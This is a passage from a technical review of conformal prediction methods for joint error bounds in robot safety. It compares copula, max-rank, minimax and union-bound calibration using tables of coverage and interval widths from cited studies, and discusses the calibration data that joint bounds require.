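- The empirical copula assumes no formula. It counts the share of calibration examples in which every error is within its level, so it solves nearly the same problem as max-rank.

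None of the three copulas has a proof of finite-sample coverage. The independent and Gumbel copulas assume a form of dependence that may be wrong, and the empirical copula uses the same examples to estimate the dependence and to set the radii. The empirical copula's average coverage was below the target on six of eight data sets, mostly by a small amount. Messoudi and colleagues suggest the Gumbel copula for users who prefer to be cautious.

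Timans and colleagues also tried these methods on their three data sets, which cover website traffic, river flows and product prices. The table shows the average interval width over 100 random splits, with the observed joint coverage in brackets. The target for joint coverage was again 90%.

| Method | Traffic, 3 quantities | River flows, 8 quantities | Prices, 16 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni split | 46.7 (95%) | 7.18 (92%) | 794 (96%) |
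| Gumbel copula | 30.2 (90%) | 6.55 (91%) | 698 (94%) |
| Empirical copula | 34.4 (92%) | 6.32 (91%) | 579 (91%) |
| Maximum without scales | 53.8 (91%) | 6.76 (90%) | 582 (90%) |
| Max-rank | 32.3 (91%) | 6.08 (90%) | 564 (90%) |

On the traffic data, the maximum without scales gave wider intervals than the Bonferroni split, and lower coverage. Poor scaling widened the intervals more than the union bound did. Max-rank gave the narrowest intervals on the two larger data sets, and its average coverage met the target on all three. Its lack of an exact guarantee seems to matter little when there are few quantities and at least hundreds of examples.

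### Unequal levels from a copula

Messoudi and colleagues describe how to choose different levels for different errors as an open question. Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting*, propose an answer for the steps of a forecast. They estimate each step's error distribution on one calibration set. They then use a second set to search for the levels with the smallest sum for which all errors fall within their levels in at least 1−α of the examples, after a small correction for sample size.

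Each level is one minus a miss rate, so minimizing the sum of the levels maximizes the total miss rate. That total has little to do with the size of the radii. For two independent errors at α = 0.05, it is between 5.00% and 5.06% however the engineer divides it, so minimizing the sum gives almost no basis for choosing a split. In Sun and Yu's comparison, unequal levels reduced the average area by 14% on COVID-19 case forecasts and increased it by 8% on vehicle trajectories. They found no significant difference overall.

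The literature disagrees about whether this method has a finite-sample guarantee. Sun and Yu present a proof, and later work on medical imaging accepts it. However, *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* describes copula methods as valid only asymptotically, in the limit of unlimited data. The proof orders one vector of errors below another if each of its entries is no larger than the matching entry in the other. Many pairs of vectors can't be compared this way, so a new vector has no definite rank among the old ones.

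The 19-episode example supports the same conclusion. If the second set has 19 examples and the first is very large, the search again sets each radius at about the largest error in the second set, and three independent errors have joint coverage close to 85.7%. In trials with ample data, the method's average coverage was between 90.0% and 91.3%, against a target of 90%. For COVID-19 cases, with only 100 calibration series, coverage fell below the target in one of three trials.

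### Equal miss rates with an exact guarantee

Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, restore the guarantee by taking the ranks from a separate tuning set. They replace each calibration error with the fraction of tuning errors that are no larger, keep the highest fraction in each example, and calibrate one threshold on these maxima. Because the tuning set is fixed before calibration, the highest fraction is an ordinary maximum score, and joint coverage is at least 1−α for any sample size.

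The method is called minimax because it aims to minimize the largest individual coverage, so that no radius is needlessly large. Equal levels achieve this because, if some unequal levels give enough joint coverage, raising them all to the highest one still gives enough and leaves the highest level unchanged. The engineer therefore needs to find only one number. Wen and colleagues prove that their threshold reaches this optimum as both data sets grow. The joint guarantee is exact, but the individual levels are equal only asymptotically.

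One test of the minimax method used magnetic resonance images, with intervals for four measures of image quality. Another method, which scaled the errors by estimated interval widths, covered one measure almost 100% of the time, with a very wide interval, and covered another much less often. The minimax method balanced coverage across the four measures.

This method needs a large tuning set. In a simulation with three quantities, its balance across components matched the rival method's only with about 5,000 tuning examples. If more than a fraction α of the calibration episodes contain an error larger than any tuning error for the same component, the threshold becomes 1 and every radius is infinite. When components rarely miss together, the minimum needed to avoid this is roughly m/α tuning episodes for m components. At α = 0.05, that is 60 episodes for three components and 1,200 for sixty.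 A Bonferroni split needs about as many episodes for calibration.

Equal miss rates also don't minimise a robot's margin. In the example with the long-tailed predictor, each component would miss 2.5% of the time and the margin would be about 0.66 m, 15 cm more than with the unequal union bound. Equal rates make more sense when each interval matters individually, as when a doctor reads several measurements.

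### Scales that include the new episode

*Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* avoids the second split by letting the new episode help to set the scales:

1. Choose a level γ and let m′ = ⌈γ(n+1)⌉.
2. Define each component's scale as the m′-th smallest of its n+1 errors, counting the unknown new error with the n recorded ones. The new episode then enters the scales in the same way as the others, so all n+1 scores are exchangeable.
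3. Bound the unknown scale. Adding one error to a sorted list can move the m′-th smallest by at most one place, so the scale lies between Lⱼ, the recorded error at position m′−1, and Uⱼ, the one at position m′.
4. Compute the calibration scores with the smaller scales Lⱼ, take the usual threshold λ, and set the radii to λ·Uⱼ.

Using Lⱼ in one place and Uⱼ in the other is deliberately pessimistic, and it keeps the joint coverage at or above 1−α. On the nine invented corridor episodes, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.28 and the radii are 5.4, 2.9 and 31.9 cm. Their total is about 40 cm, compared with 32.5 cm for the scales fixed by hand. With more episodes, Lⱼ and Uⱼ move closer together and this penalty shrinks.

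Fan and Sesia's earlier method also counts the new example among the old ones, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of the errors. The pedestrian error in the long-tailed example has an infinite standard deviation, so a scale based on quantiles is safer there.

A less pessimistic version replaces the single box of radii with a union of up to 2ᵐ boxes. Across 29 data sets with 2 to 16 quantities, this version with γ = 1−α had the best average rank for volume among the seven methods tested. A planner that adds its radii would have to use the box with the largest sum. Finding that box is easy for three components, which need at most eight boxes, but hardly practical for sixty errors.

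An extremely accurate component can push joint coverage below its target. On one data set, the model predicted one of four quantities so well that more than 80% of its errors were exactly zero. With γ = 0.8, that quantity's scale was zero, and joint coverage fell to 78.9% against a target of 90%. Setting γ to at least 1−α fixed the problem there, but on another data set γ = 1−α gave coverage of only about 87%. A dynamics model that is exact in most episodes could cause the same problem.

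### The miss rate of each component

An engineer may also want to know one component's miss rate, for instance because its team has its own safety target. The table shows what each method implies about that rate, assuming exchangeable episodes and no ties.

| Method | Joint coverage of at least 1−α | Miss rate of component j |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound, shares fixed in advance | exact guarantee | between αⱼ − 1/(n+1) and αⱼ |
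| Maximum score, scales fixed in advance or tuned separately | exact guarantee | at most α |
| Wen and colleagues | exact guarantee | at most α, and equal for all components in the limit |
| *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* | exact guarantee | at most α |
| Max-rank, or empirical copula with equal levels | approximate | roughly equal for all components |
| Sun and Yu | approximate, despite the published proof | depends on the levels found by the search |

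For each component, the maximum score guarantees only a miss rate of at most α. One component may account for the whole 5% while another never misses, as happened with metres and radians. The individual miss rates can also add up to more than α, because several components may miss in the same episode.

The engineer can estimate from the calibration data how the components share the misses. With 999 episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, so 49 episodes lie above it, and the engineer can count how many of these each component's errors caused. If pedestrian errors caused nearly all of them, a larger pedestrian scale would move some of the allowance to the other components, though the new scale would need fresh calibration episodes.

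If one component must meet a stricter limit, such as a 1% miss rate, the engineer can calibrate a separate radius for it and use the larger of that radius and the one from the maximum score. Both guarantees then hold, even if both radii come from the same episodes, because enlarging a radius can only reduce misses.

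## How conservative the union bound is in theory and in experiments

The union bound has three separate drawbacks however the engineer divides α, and published comparisons tend to mix them up. Overlapping misses leave part of α unused. When errors are long-tailed, leaving that part unused widens the error bounds by more metres. The small miss rates allotted to each component also require large calibration sets.

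### Overlapping misses

When three components split α = 0.05 equally under Bonferroni, each component's bound misses with probability 1/60. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (59/60)³, or 4.92%, so the union bound of 5% is only slightly conservative. With sixty independent bounds that each miss with probability 1/1200, the probability of at least one miss is still 4.88%. But if the misses always coincide, that probability is 1.67% for three bounds and 0.083% for sixty, while the union bound remains 5%.

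The number of bounds therefore matters only in combination with overlap. If N is the number of misses in a run, then

mean of N = P(at least one miss) × (mean of N among runs with at least one miss).

The union bound is the sum of the miss rates, so it overstates the risk of at least one miss by a factor equal to the average number of misses in a run that has any. If those runs average six misses, the bound is six times the actual risk. This makes the overlap fairly easy to estimate from published coverage figures.

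### Long tails

Unused allowance makes the radii larger than necessary, because a smaller miss rate requires a larger radius. Suppose all m errors have the same distribution and scale, and there are enough data to find every quantile. The union bound then sets each radius at the 1−α/m quantile of the error. A maximum score sets it somewhere between the 1−α quantile, if the errors are identical, and the 1−α/m quantile, if the misses never coincide. The ratio of the larger quantile to the smaller is therefore the largest factor by which the union bound's radius can exceed the maximum score's. The table gives this ratio for α = 0.05. Its last two rows use the heading and pedestrian errors from the earlier two-component example.

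| Error distribution | 3 bounds | 60 bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between zero and a fixed limit | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Absolute value of a standard normal | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Exponential (heading error) | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| Long-tailed (pedestrian error) | 1.73 | 7.75 |

Sixty perfectly overlapping bounds enlarge the radii by only 5% when the errors are uniform, but make them almost eight times as large when the errors have the pedestrian's long tail. Lindemann and colleagues also expect the union bound to be noticeably conservative when the errors have a long tail.

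### Small calibration sets

At α = 0.05, a finite radius requires at least 19 calibration episodes for one maximum score, 59 for each of three bounds and 1,199 for each of sixty. At these minimum sizes, the radius is the largest error in the calibration set, which varies a lot from one set to the next. With 59 episodes and absolute standard normal errors, the largest error has an 80% chance of lying between 2.07 and 3.12, while the target quantile is 2.39. With the same 59 episodes, the radius for a maximum score is the third-largest score, which is more stable.

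Rounding can also waste part of α. With 2,398 episodes, the radius for a miss rate of 1/1200 is still the largest recorded error, which gives an actual miss rate of 1/2399. Sixty of these rates total only 2.5%, so the engineer loses half of α even if no misses overlap. One more episode allows the second-largest error and brings the total back to 5%. A maximum score calibrated on the same 2,398 episodes would lose only 0.04 percentage points to rounding.

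### Three normal errors

The next table compares the methods for three errors, each distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable. It gives the total allowance the planner must add to the contact distance at α = 0.05, with equal scales and unlimited data. This allowance is the sum of the three radii for the union bound and the maximum score, and the 95% quantile of E₁ + E₂ + E₃ for the calibrated sum.

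| Dependence between the errors | Union bound | Maximum score | Calibrated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 7.18 | 7.16 | 4.27 |
| Two identical, the third independent | 7.18 | 6.71 | 4.91 |
| All three identical | 7.18 | 5.88 | 5.88 |

The union bound uses a radius of 2.394 for each error, however the errors depend on each other. If the errors are independent, the maximum score gives a radius of 2.388, because each error must stay within its radius with probability 0.95^(1/3), or about 98.3%. If the errors are identical, a single 95% quantile of 1.960 works for all three.

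Replacing the union bound with a calibrated maximum score barely reduces the allowance if the errors are independent, and reduces it by 18% if they are identical. Calibrating a margin score, here the sum of the errors, gives the same allowance as the maximum score if the errors are identical. Its reduction is largest, about 40%, if they are independent, because three independent errors are seldom large together.

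Much of the remaining conservatism arises because separate radii form a box, and the planner has to allow for its worst corner. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar problem with two predicted quantities whose true distribution has circular contours. The methods that produce rectangular regions fit these contours poorly, even when they adapt the rectangle's size to the input.

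### The mixed scheme

When two errors are identical and the third is independent, the engineer can get nearly all of the maximum score's benefit by combining only the two identical errors. Those two share a maximum score and the third has its own radius, each with a miss rate of 2.5%. Each error's radius is then 2.241, so the total allowance is 6.72, compared with 6.71 when all three errors share one maximum score.

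The same idea suits a robot whose errors are strongly dependent over time but less so across components. This mixed scheme works as follows.

1. For each component, divide the error at every time step by its scale and keep the largest ratio in the episode.
2. Calibrate one threshold per component on these scores, with miss rates α₁, α₂ and α₃.
3. Add the three miss rates. The probability that any of the 60 errors exceeds its radius is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃.

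The sum has three terms however long the run is. With α = 0.05 split equally among them, this reduces the minimum calibration size from 1,199 episodes to 59 and the largest possible overstatement of the risk from a factor of 60 to a factor of three. The table gives the total allowance at each time step under this scheme for the run past the pedestrian, again with absolute standard normal errors.

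| Dependence among the 60 errors | Union over all 60 | Mixed scheme | Maximum over all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10.02 | 10.02 | 10.00 |
| Identical over time, independent across components | 10.02 | 7.18 | 7.16 |
| All identical | 10.02 | 7.18 | 5.88 |

In the middle row, which is probably the most realistic for many robots, the mixed scheme removes almost all of the avoidable conservatism. It does much worse than the full maximum only if the components also miss together. As with any separate bounds, each component's scales only need to make its own time steps comparable.

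Some of the systems described earlier combine union bounds and joint calibration, but only within one component. The pedestrian planner with the union bound takes a maximum over pedestrians and adds miss rates over time, while the regional perception bounds of Waite and colleagues take a maximum over time and add miss rates over regions. The planner's choice looks less efficient, because forecasts of the same pedestrian at neighbouring steps are likely to fail together.

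### Pedestrian paths and a fighter jet's altitude

The most careful measurements are of union bounds across time steps. Cleaveland and colleagues compared the union bound with their optimised maximum score in two simulations, each with a target of 95% joint coverage and 100 random splits of the data. One predictor forecast pedestrians' positions over 20 steps and the other a fighter jet's altitude over 25 steps, both up to 2.5 seconds ahead.

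| Forecast | Union bound | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian position | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Jet altitude | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The union bound covered more than it had to. For the pedestrians, rounding explains part of the excess. Each step had an allowed miss rate of 0.25%, and with about 600 calibration trajectories the radius is the largest recorded error. The actual miss rates add up to slightly more than 3% rather than the allowed 5%. Only 0.55% of test trajectories had a miss, so those trajectories must have averaged about six misses each. The same calculation for the jet gives six or seven. Misses at different time steps evidently overlap a great deal in both systems.

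The maximum score shrank the pedestrian regions by a larger proportion than the altitude intervals, although the excess coverage was about the same. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails. To check, they plotted the 95% quantile of the errors at each step against the higher quantile that the union bound uses, and the two were much further apart for the pedestrians. This comparison separates the effect of overlap, which wasted a similar share of α in both simulations, from the effect of the tail, which determined how much that share enlarged the regions or intervals.

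In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues repeated the pedestrian experiment 500 times with the same simulator and 596 calibration trajectories. The union bound covered 99.4% of trajectories on average. Two versions of the maximum score, one with scales from a simple formula and one with optimised scales, covered 94.6%, slightly under the target. The optimised scales gave the smallest regions. Because the set-up is very similar, the repeat confirms the earlier measurement but provides little evidence about other predictors.

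### Boxes around railway signals

Overlap can be smaller when the bounds concern different parts of one prediction. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studies software that finds railway signals in images filmed from the front of trains. The detector draws a box around each signal, and the conformal step moves all four sides outwards so that the enlarged box contains the true box with 90% probability. The guarantee applies only to signals the detector finds.

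The Bonferroni split allows each side a miss rate of 2.5%. The maximum score takes the largest of the four errors and uses one margin for all sides. The table gives results for margins measured in pixels. Stretch is the square root of the ratio of the enlarged box's area to the original area, so a stretch of 1.5 means the sides are about 50% longer.

| Detector | Stretch, Bonferroni | Stretch, maximum | Coverage, Bonferroni | Coverage, maximum |
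|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.45 | 1.35 | 95% | 93% |
| DETR-ResNet50 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 100% | 99% |
| DiffusionDet | 1.88 | 1.53 | 96% | 92% |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 1.34 | 1.33 | 95% | 94% |
| DETR-ResNet50, fine-tuned | 1.69 | 1.61 | 96% | 95% |

The saving was large for DiffusionDet and negligible for the fine-tuned YOLOv5m. With margins proportional to box size, the saving ranged from 0 to 0.16 in stretch. The maximum score might have done better with a separate scale for each side, since Andéol and colleagues noticed that the boxes seemed to need larger corrections at the top and on the right.

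Some of the excess coverage does not come from the union bound. The maximum score covered 99% of the boxes from the original DETR detector, although its average coverage should be close to 90% with exchangeable data and no ties. The calibration and test images may have differed, or the detector may have found too few signals for a reliable estimate. Comparing the two methods on the same detector is therefore more informative than comparing either with the target.

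The excess coverage of the Bonferroni split also varied across the three regression datasets that Timans and colleagues tested.

### Surgical instruments

The Bonferroni split was not conservative in a study of brain surgery. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted how an instrument would move over the next eight frames of an endoscopic video. They calibrated one interval for the angle of the movement and another for its length. They used six patients for calibration and four for testing, and repeated the evaluation 20 times with the two sets reshuffled.

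For a joint target of 60%, standard conformal intervals for the angle and length covered 59.3% of cases with the Bonferroni split. Each interval was allowed to miss 20% of the time, so joint coverage should be 64% if the misses are independent and 60% if they never occur together. With the Šidák level, it should be 60% if the misses are independent and 54.9% if they never occur together, and observed coverage was 55.2%. Both results suggest that the angle and length intervals seldom missed together. If so, the union bound was nearly exact, and the Šidák level made the intervals too narrow to reach the target.

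The evidence is weak, however. Coverage varied by about eight percentage points between repetitions, and all the data came from ten patients. A target of 60% is also far below what a safety claim needs. At a joint target of 95%, whether two components miss independently or never miss together changes joint coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Max-rank covered 58.2%, much the same as the Bonferroni split, but it divided the allowance very differently. Its angle interval was narrower, at 106° rather than 170°, while its length interval was twice as wide, at 0.83 of the image's dimensions rather than 0.41. Sangalli and colleagues first rescaled the errors to lie between 0 and 1. A purely rank-based method would not need this step, so their procedure may have been closer to an ordinary maximum score. Neither method was clearly less conservative than the other.

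### Learned dynamics

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* compares the two methods for learned dynamics models in seven control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone. Both methods had a total miss rate of 10% and 1,000 calibration trajectories. The maximum-score method used 100 of those trajectories to choose its scales. The paper then reports how many of 2,000 new trajectories were proved safe up to a given time step using the reachable sets.

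The two methods proved almost the same level of safety in most tasks, but the union bound did better in one, a drone moving in two dimensions. The paper attributes the agreement to the best weights for the maximum score, which were often nearly uniform, and it equates uniform weights with the union bound. But uniform weights only give every time step the same radius. The threshold still comes from the distribution of the maximum, so it can be much smaller than a radius with a miss rate of α/T.

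The measure of safety probably explains more. It takes the share of trajectories proved safe, subtracts about three percentage points for sampling error and multiplies the result by 0.9 and 0.95, so it can never exceed 83%. If every trajectory passes under both methods, both reach that ceiling, however different their radii are. The union bound may have done better for the drone because the weights minimise the calibrated threshold and not the risk of touching an unsafe state, so they could easily leave too large a radius when the drone has least room. The comparison shows that excess coverage need not reduce the safety an engineer can prove, but it doesn't measure how much excess there was.

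### A maximum score with more coverage than Bonferroni

The results in *PASC* seem to contradict the theory. Its pipeline has three language models. The first finds names in a text, the second links each name to a database entry, and the third assigns each name a type, such as a person or an organisation. *PASC* takes the maximum of the three stages' scores without scaling them. The table gives joint coverage with 1,000 calibration samples and 500 test samples, averaged over five resamplings.

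| Target | Bonferroni split | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

*PASC* presents the maximum score's 96.4% coverage at the 90% target as an advantage over Bonferroni's 93.4%, but higher coverage is a disadvantage for a method meant to be less conservative. The maximum score left 6.4 percentage points of its error allowance unused, compared with 3.4 for the Bonferroni split. Without ties, the maximum score's average coverage could not exceed 90.1%.

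Ties are the most likely explanation. If many samples share the highest score, the threshold lands on that score and covers all of them at once. This fits the results, since coverage was 96.4% at both the 90% and 95% targets, and the threshold at the 90% target was the same in all five resamplings. An engineer could break ties at random to bring the coverage back to the target.

The missing scales probably made the problem worse. The three scores aren't comparable, even though they all lie between 0 and 1. The third stage's scores cluster around 0.01 and 0.77, so they may well set the threshold for the other two stages. The first model's output for a name could then be quite uncertain and still count as covered.

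*PASC*'s own checks suggest that coverage was only 76.6% at the 80% target because the calibration and test texts were not exchangeable. When the paper pooled the first stage's scores and split them at random 200 times, coverage at the 95% target averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. On the actual split it was 90.6%. A Bonferroni split of α with tuned shares also fell short, covering 83.4% at the 90% target. Ties cannot explain the shortfall at the 80% target, because they only raise coverage. *PASC* attributes that shortfall to a single threshold being less suitable at a high α, but the theorem holds for every α.

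Another problem is that "coverage" in *PASC* means that all three models were confident enough, not that their answers were right. The first stage's score, for example, is one minus the probability that the model assigns to its own predicted label, whatever the true label is. With only 200 calibration samples, coverage was in the expected order, at 93.4% for the maximum score and 96.4% for the Bonferroni split. Overall, *PASC* is poor evidence about how conservative either method is.

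### Misses in different components

Most of these comparisons involve errors within a single component: across the time steps of one forecast or dynamics model, the sides of one detected box, or the angle and length of one movement. None measures perception, dynamics and agent prediction errors in the same runs, as the corridor robot would require. Strong overlap between errors at neighbouring time steps is weak evidence about whether a localiser and a pedestrian predictor fail together.

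The nearest evidence again comes from language models. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) examined a pipeline that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. Each stage had an allowed miss rate of 5%. Across six models and two datasets, at least one stage missed in 7.3% of cases on average, compared with the 10% the union bound allows. Li did not calibrate a maximum score for comparison.

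The average combines very different results from two datasets. On one dataset, the correlation between the two stages' misses was close to zero, and the total miss rate averaged 9.7%. Two independent stages that each miss 5% of the time have a total miss rate of 9.75%, so the union bound of 10% was almost exact. On the other dataset, the correlation averaged 0.58 and the total miss rate was only 4.8%. Overlap between the misses explains part of this, but if each stage had missed the allowed 5%, the total at that correlation would still have been about 7.0%. The individual stages must therefore also have missed less often than allowed.

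Li also looked for the source of the overlap by pairing the first stage of one language model with the second stage of another. Some dependence remained, which suggests that the stages failed together because some inputs were hard for every model, not because they used the same model. If this carries over to robots, giving perception and prediction to separate teams would not make their misses independent, since a dark, crowded lobby could cause both to miss.

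An engineer who has measured the overlap can subtract some of it from the union bound. For two components,

P(M₁ or M₂) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) − P(M₁ and M₂).

With three components, subtracting all three pairwise overlaps can give a result below the true probability of at least one miss. If each component misses with probability 1.67% and the misses always coincide, the result is zero, although the true probability is 1.67%. Li proves that the bound still holds if we subtract only the overlaps of pairs that link the components without forming a loop, such as perception with dynamics and perception with pedestrian prediction. In a run with k misses, at most k − 1 of these pairs can miss together, so the number of misses minus the number of such pairs is still at least one. In the example, subtracting two overlaps instead of three gives 1.67%, which is the true probability.

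The provable gain over the union bound can be much smaller than the real one, because the engineer has to estimate how much the components' failures overlap from a finite sample. In Li's experiments, combining separate certificates with a lower limit on this overlap tightened the bound by only 0.6% on average. Measuring the whole pipeline's failure rate directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the Bonferroni bound when the sample was large enough, but a looser one when the sample was smaller.

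Measured overlap can also be an artefact. In an earlier version of Li's pipeline, the second stage derived its label from the first by a fixed rule, and the average correlation was 0.78. When the second stage was trained separately, the average fell to 0.30. The same effect could occur with the corridor robot if the engineer computed the pedestrian error from positions the robot had estimated. A localisation error would then appear in both scores, and the two components would seem to miss together much more often than they really do.

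## What data joint calibration requires and what separate data allow

A maximum score or a margin score needs joint data: calibration episodes in which the errors of all components were recorded together. The union bound can work with separate recordings for each component. Joint data are hard to collect and lose their value when the robot changes. Separate data are easier to collect, but their bounds hold only under conditions that engineers can easily overlook.

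### One joint example

For the corridor robot, one joint example is a complete run past a pedestrian. A reference system, such as motion capture or overhead cameras, records the true positions of the robot and the pedestrian at all 20 steps. The engineer compares these positions with the robot's estimates and predictions for the same steps, which gives all 60 errors. The example is usable under three conditions.

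- The engineer freezes the perception model, dynamics model, predictor, planner and safety filter before the first calibration run and deploys them unchanged.
- The robot and the reference system agree on the time. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, a clock difference of 0.1 seconds creates a false error of 14 cm.
- No part of the run has entered the training data or the choice of scales. *Predictive Semantic Safety* ensures this by dividing its data by complete trajectories.

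Real data of this kind are scarce. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) matches pedestrian tracks seen by a moving robot's camera with the same people's tracks from overhead cameras. Its 210 minutes of recordings yield 36,947 pairs, each with 3.2 seconds of perceived track and the true track for the next 4.8 seconds. But the pairs come from overlapping eight-second windows, and one window can contain several people. At most 1,575 windows fit into 210 minutes without overlapping, and adjacent windows may well show the same people. The number of independent examples is therefore far below 36,947. The pairs also cover only perception and prediction, so the engineer would still have to record the dynamics errors.

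*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) objects to conformal prediction on the grounds that real trajectory data sets are often too small to divide into training, calibration and test sets. It prefers predictors that learn well-calibrated uncertainty in training. This saves data, but training alone doesn't give a finite-sample guarantee for new runs.

### Why n counts episodes

Ten runs are too few for a 5% claim, however many frames they contain. Suppose an engineer has ten runs with one error at each of 20 steps and counts the 200 errors as separate examples. Split conformal prediction at α = 0.05 then returns the 191st smallest error as the radius. If the error hardly changes during a run, this radius is about the largest of ten independent errors, and a new run exceeds it with probability 1/11, or 9.1%.

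*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) corrects for this by weighting. With K calibration runs, each run gets a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its frames, and the remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite error. In the example, the ten runs have a total weight of 10/11, which is less than 95%, so the radius is correctly infinite.

This method guarantees coverage of at least 1−α, and at most 1−α + 2/(K+1) if there are no ties. But the guarantee covers a single frame drawn at random from a new run. A robot that must avoid a collision throughout the run needs the bound to hold in every frame, so the engineer still has to use the largest error in each run as that run's score.

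### Missing labels and missed pedestrians

Overhead cameras can lose people in a crowd, which leaves some runs without a complete set of true positions. Dropping those runs is risky because crowded scenes probably also produce the largest errors. Giving each incomplete run an infinite score is safer. The recorded score is then never lower than the true one, so the threshold can only rise, and the guarantee holds whatever caused the missing positions.

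Any known upper limit on the missing error can replace infinity. For example, a person who walks no faster than 2 m/s and was last seen half a second ago is within 1 m of where they were seen, so the error is at most 1 m plus the distance from there to the predicted position.

Runs with infinite scores count toward the allowed miss rate. If 49 runs may lie above the threshold and 30 have infinite scores because of missing labels, only 19 are left for real errors. In joint data, a run's score is infinite if any of its 60 errors is missing.

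A pedestrian the robot never detected has a true track but no prediction, so the run's score should be infinite, as in *Predictive Semantic Safety*. The engineer therefore needs a fixed rule for matching detections to people. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns that detection errors can change which true track a prediction is compared with, and so distort the measured prediction error.

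Filtering can hide the same problem. Liu and colleagues kept only samples in which at least three of the eight observed frames were valid. This is reasonable for comparing predictors, but the guarantee for a radius calibrated on those samples doesn't apply to someone who has just stepped out from behind a pillar and has fewer than three valid frames.

### After a component changes

A joint threshold is calibrated on the errors of one complete system. If the engineer installs a new pedestrian predictor, every calibration score could change, so the old threshold no longer guarantees joint coverage. With separate bounds, the engineer would recalibrate only the predictor's radius, provided the other components' errors stay the same.

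Under that condition, part of the old guarantee still holds. If the joint threshold had a miss rate of 3%, the probability of a miss in perception or dynamics is still at most 3%. Adding a separate radius with a 2% miss rate for the new predictor raises the total limit to 5%. An engineer who expects to replace one component often could leave part of α unused at first for later replacements.

If the recordings include raw sensor data, the engineer can also run the new predictor on the old runs and compute new scores. This is valid only if the new predictor would not have changed how the robot moved. Otherwise, the engineer needs new runs.

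*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If that distance is one percentage point, a 95% guarantee becomes at least 94%. A minor software update may therefore reduce coverage very little, but the engineer needs new data or a strong argument to show that the distance is small.

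The loss can also be large. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) calibrated a threshold so that a robot policy's disagreement score would exceed it 10% of the time. The score exceeded it 15.6% of the time on standard runs, and 33.3% of the time when the controller adapted its behaviour to the score. Applying a threshold from one suite of tasks to another raised the rate to 39%.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car accelerated. Their later method for barrier functions builds on this work, and both methods need new runs under each controller. For a calibration-conditional guarantee with a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, the 2025 paper's formula requires at least 600 runs per update.

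Repeating the calibration until the radius settles may not be enough. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that proving that such a procedure converges doesn't guarantee coverage after each update.

### A whole room as one calibration example

*Perceive With Confidence* avoids this dependence on the controller by using a complete room as each calibration example. The robot has to avoid chairs, which it detects with a pretrained model that draws a box around each object. A room's score is the worst perception error from any of 2,000 fixed robot positions.

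1. Place one to five chairs at random in a simulated room measuring 8 m by 8 m.
2. Run the detector from all 2,000 positions.
3. Find the smallest margin that, when added to every side of the predicted boxes, makes them contain all visible chairs from every position. This margin is the room's score.
4. Repeat for 400 rooms and calibrate one threshold on the 400 scores.

The allowed miss rate was 15%, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms. That confidence requires setting the threshold at roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which gave a margin of 0.75 m. Because the score covers the worst position, the threshold remains valid for a new planner that uses the same 2,000 positions.

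Chairs that the robot can't see don't count towards the score, so the planner treats unseen space as unknown and never enters it. As the robot moves, it combines its views and treats a place as free once any view shows it to be. This is safe because the threshold covers all positions at once, so the robot can rely on whichever view is most favourable. Combining views also recovers much of the space that the large margin takes away.

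For comparison, *Perceive With Confidence* calibrated a margin for the misdetection rate averaged over rooms and positions, which came to only 0.05 m. It tested both versions in 100 new simulated rooms with two planner settings, one of which gave ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal. A trial had a misdetection if the robot classified any part of a chair as free space.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Trials with a misdetection | Trials with a collision |
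|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The average-based margin was far from meeting its 15% target because the robot visits many positions in one run and needs the detector to be right at all of them. But collisions didn't closely follow misdetections. When the planner changed, collisions fell even though misdetections rose.

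*Perceive With Confidence* tested a similar margin, 0.73 m, on a real four-legged robot in 30 room layouts. The robot was safe in 90% of the trials. With the average-based margin, it had a misdetection in every trial and a collision in half of them. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than the simulated rooms used for calibration, so the two sets were not exchangeable. The result is good evidence that the method is robust, but not a direct test of the theorem.

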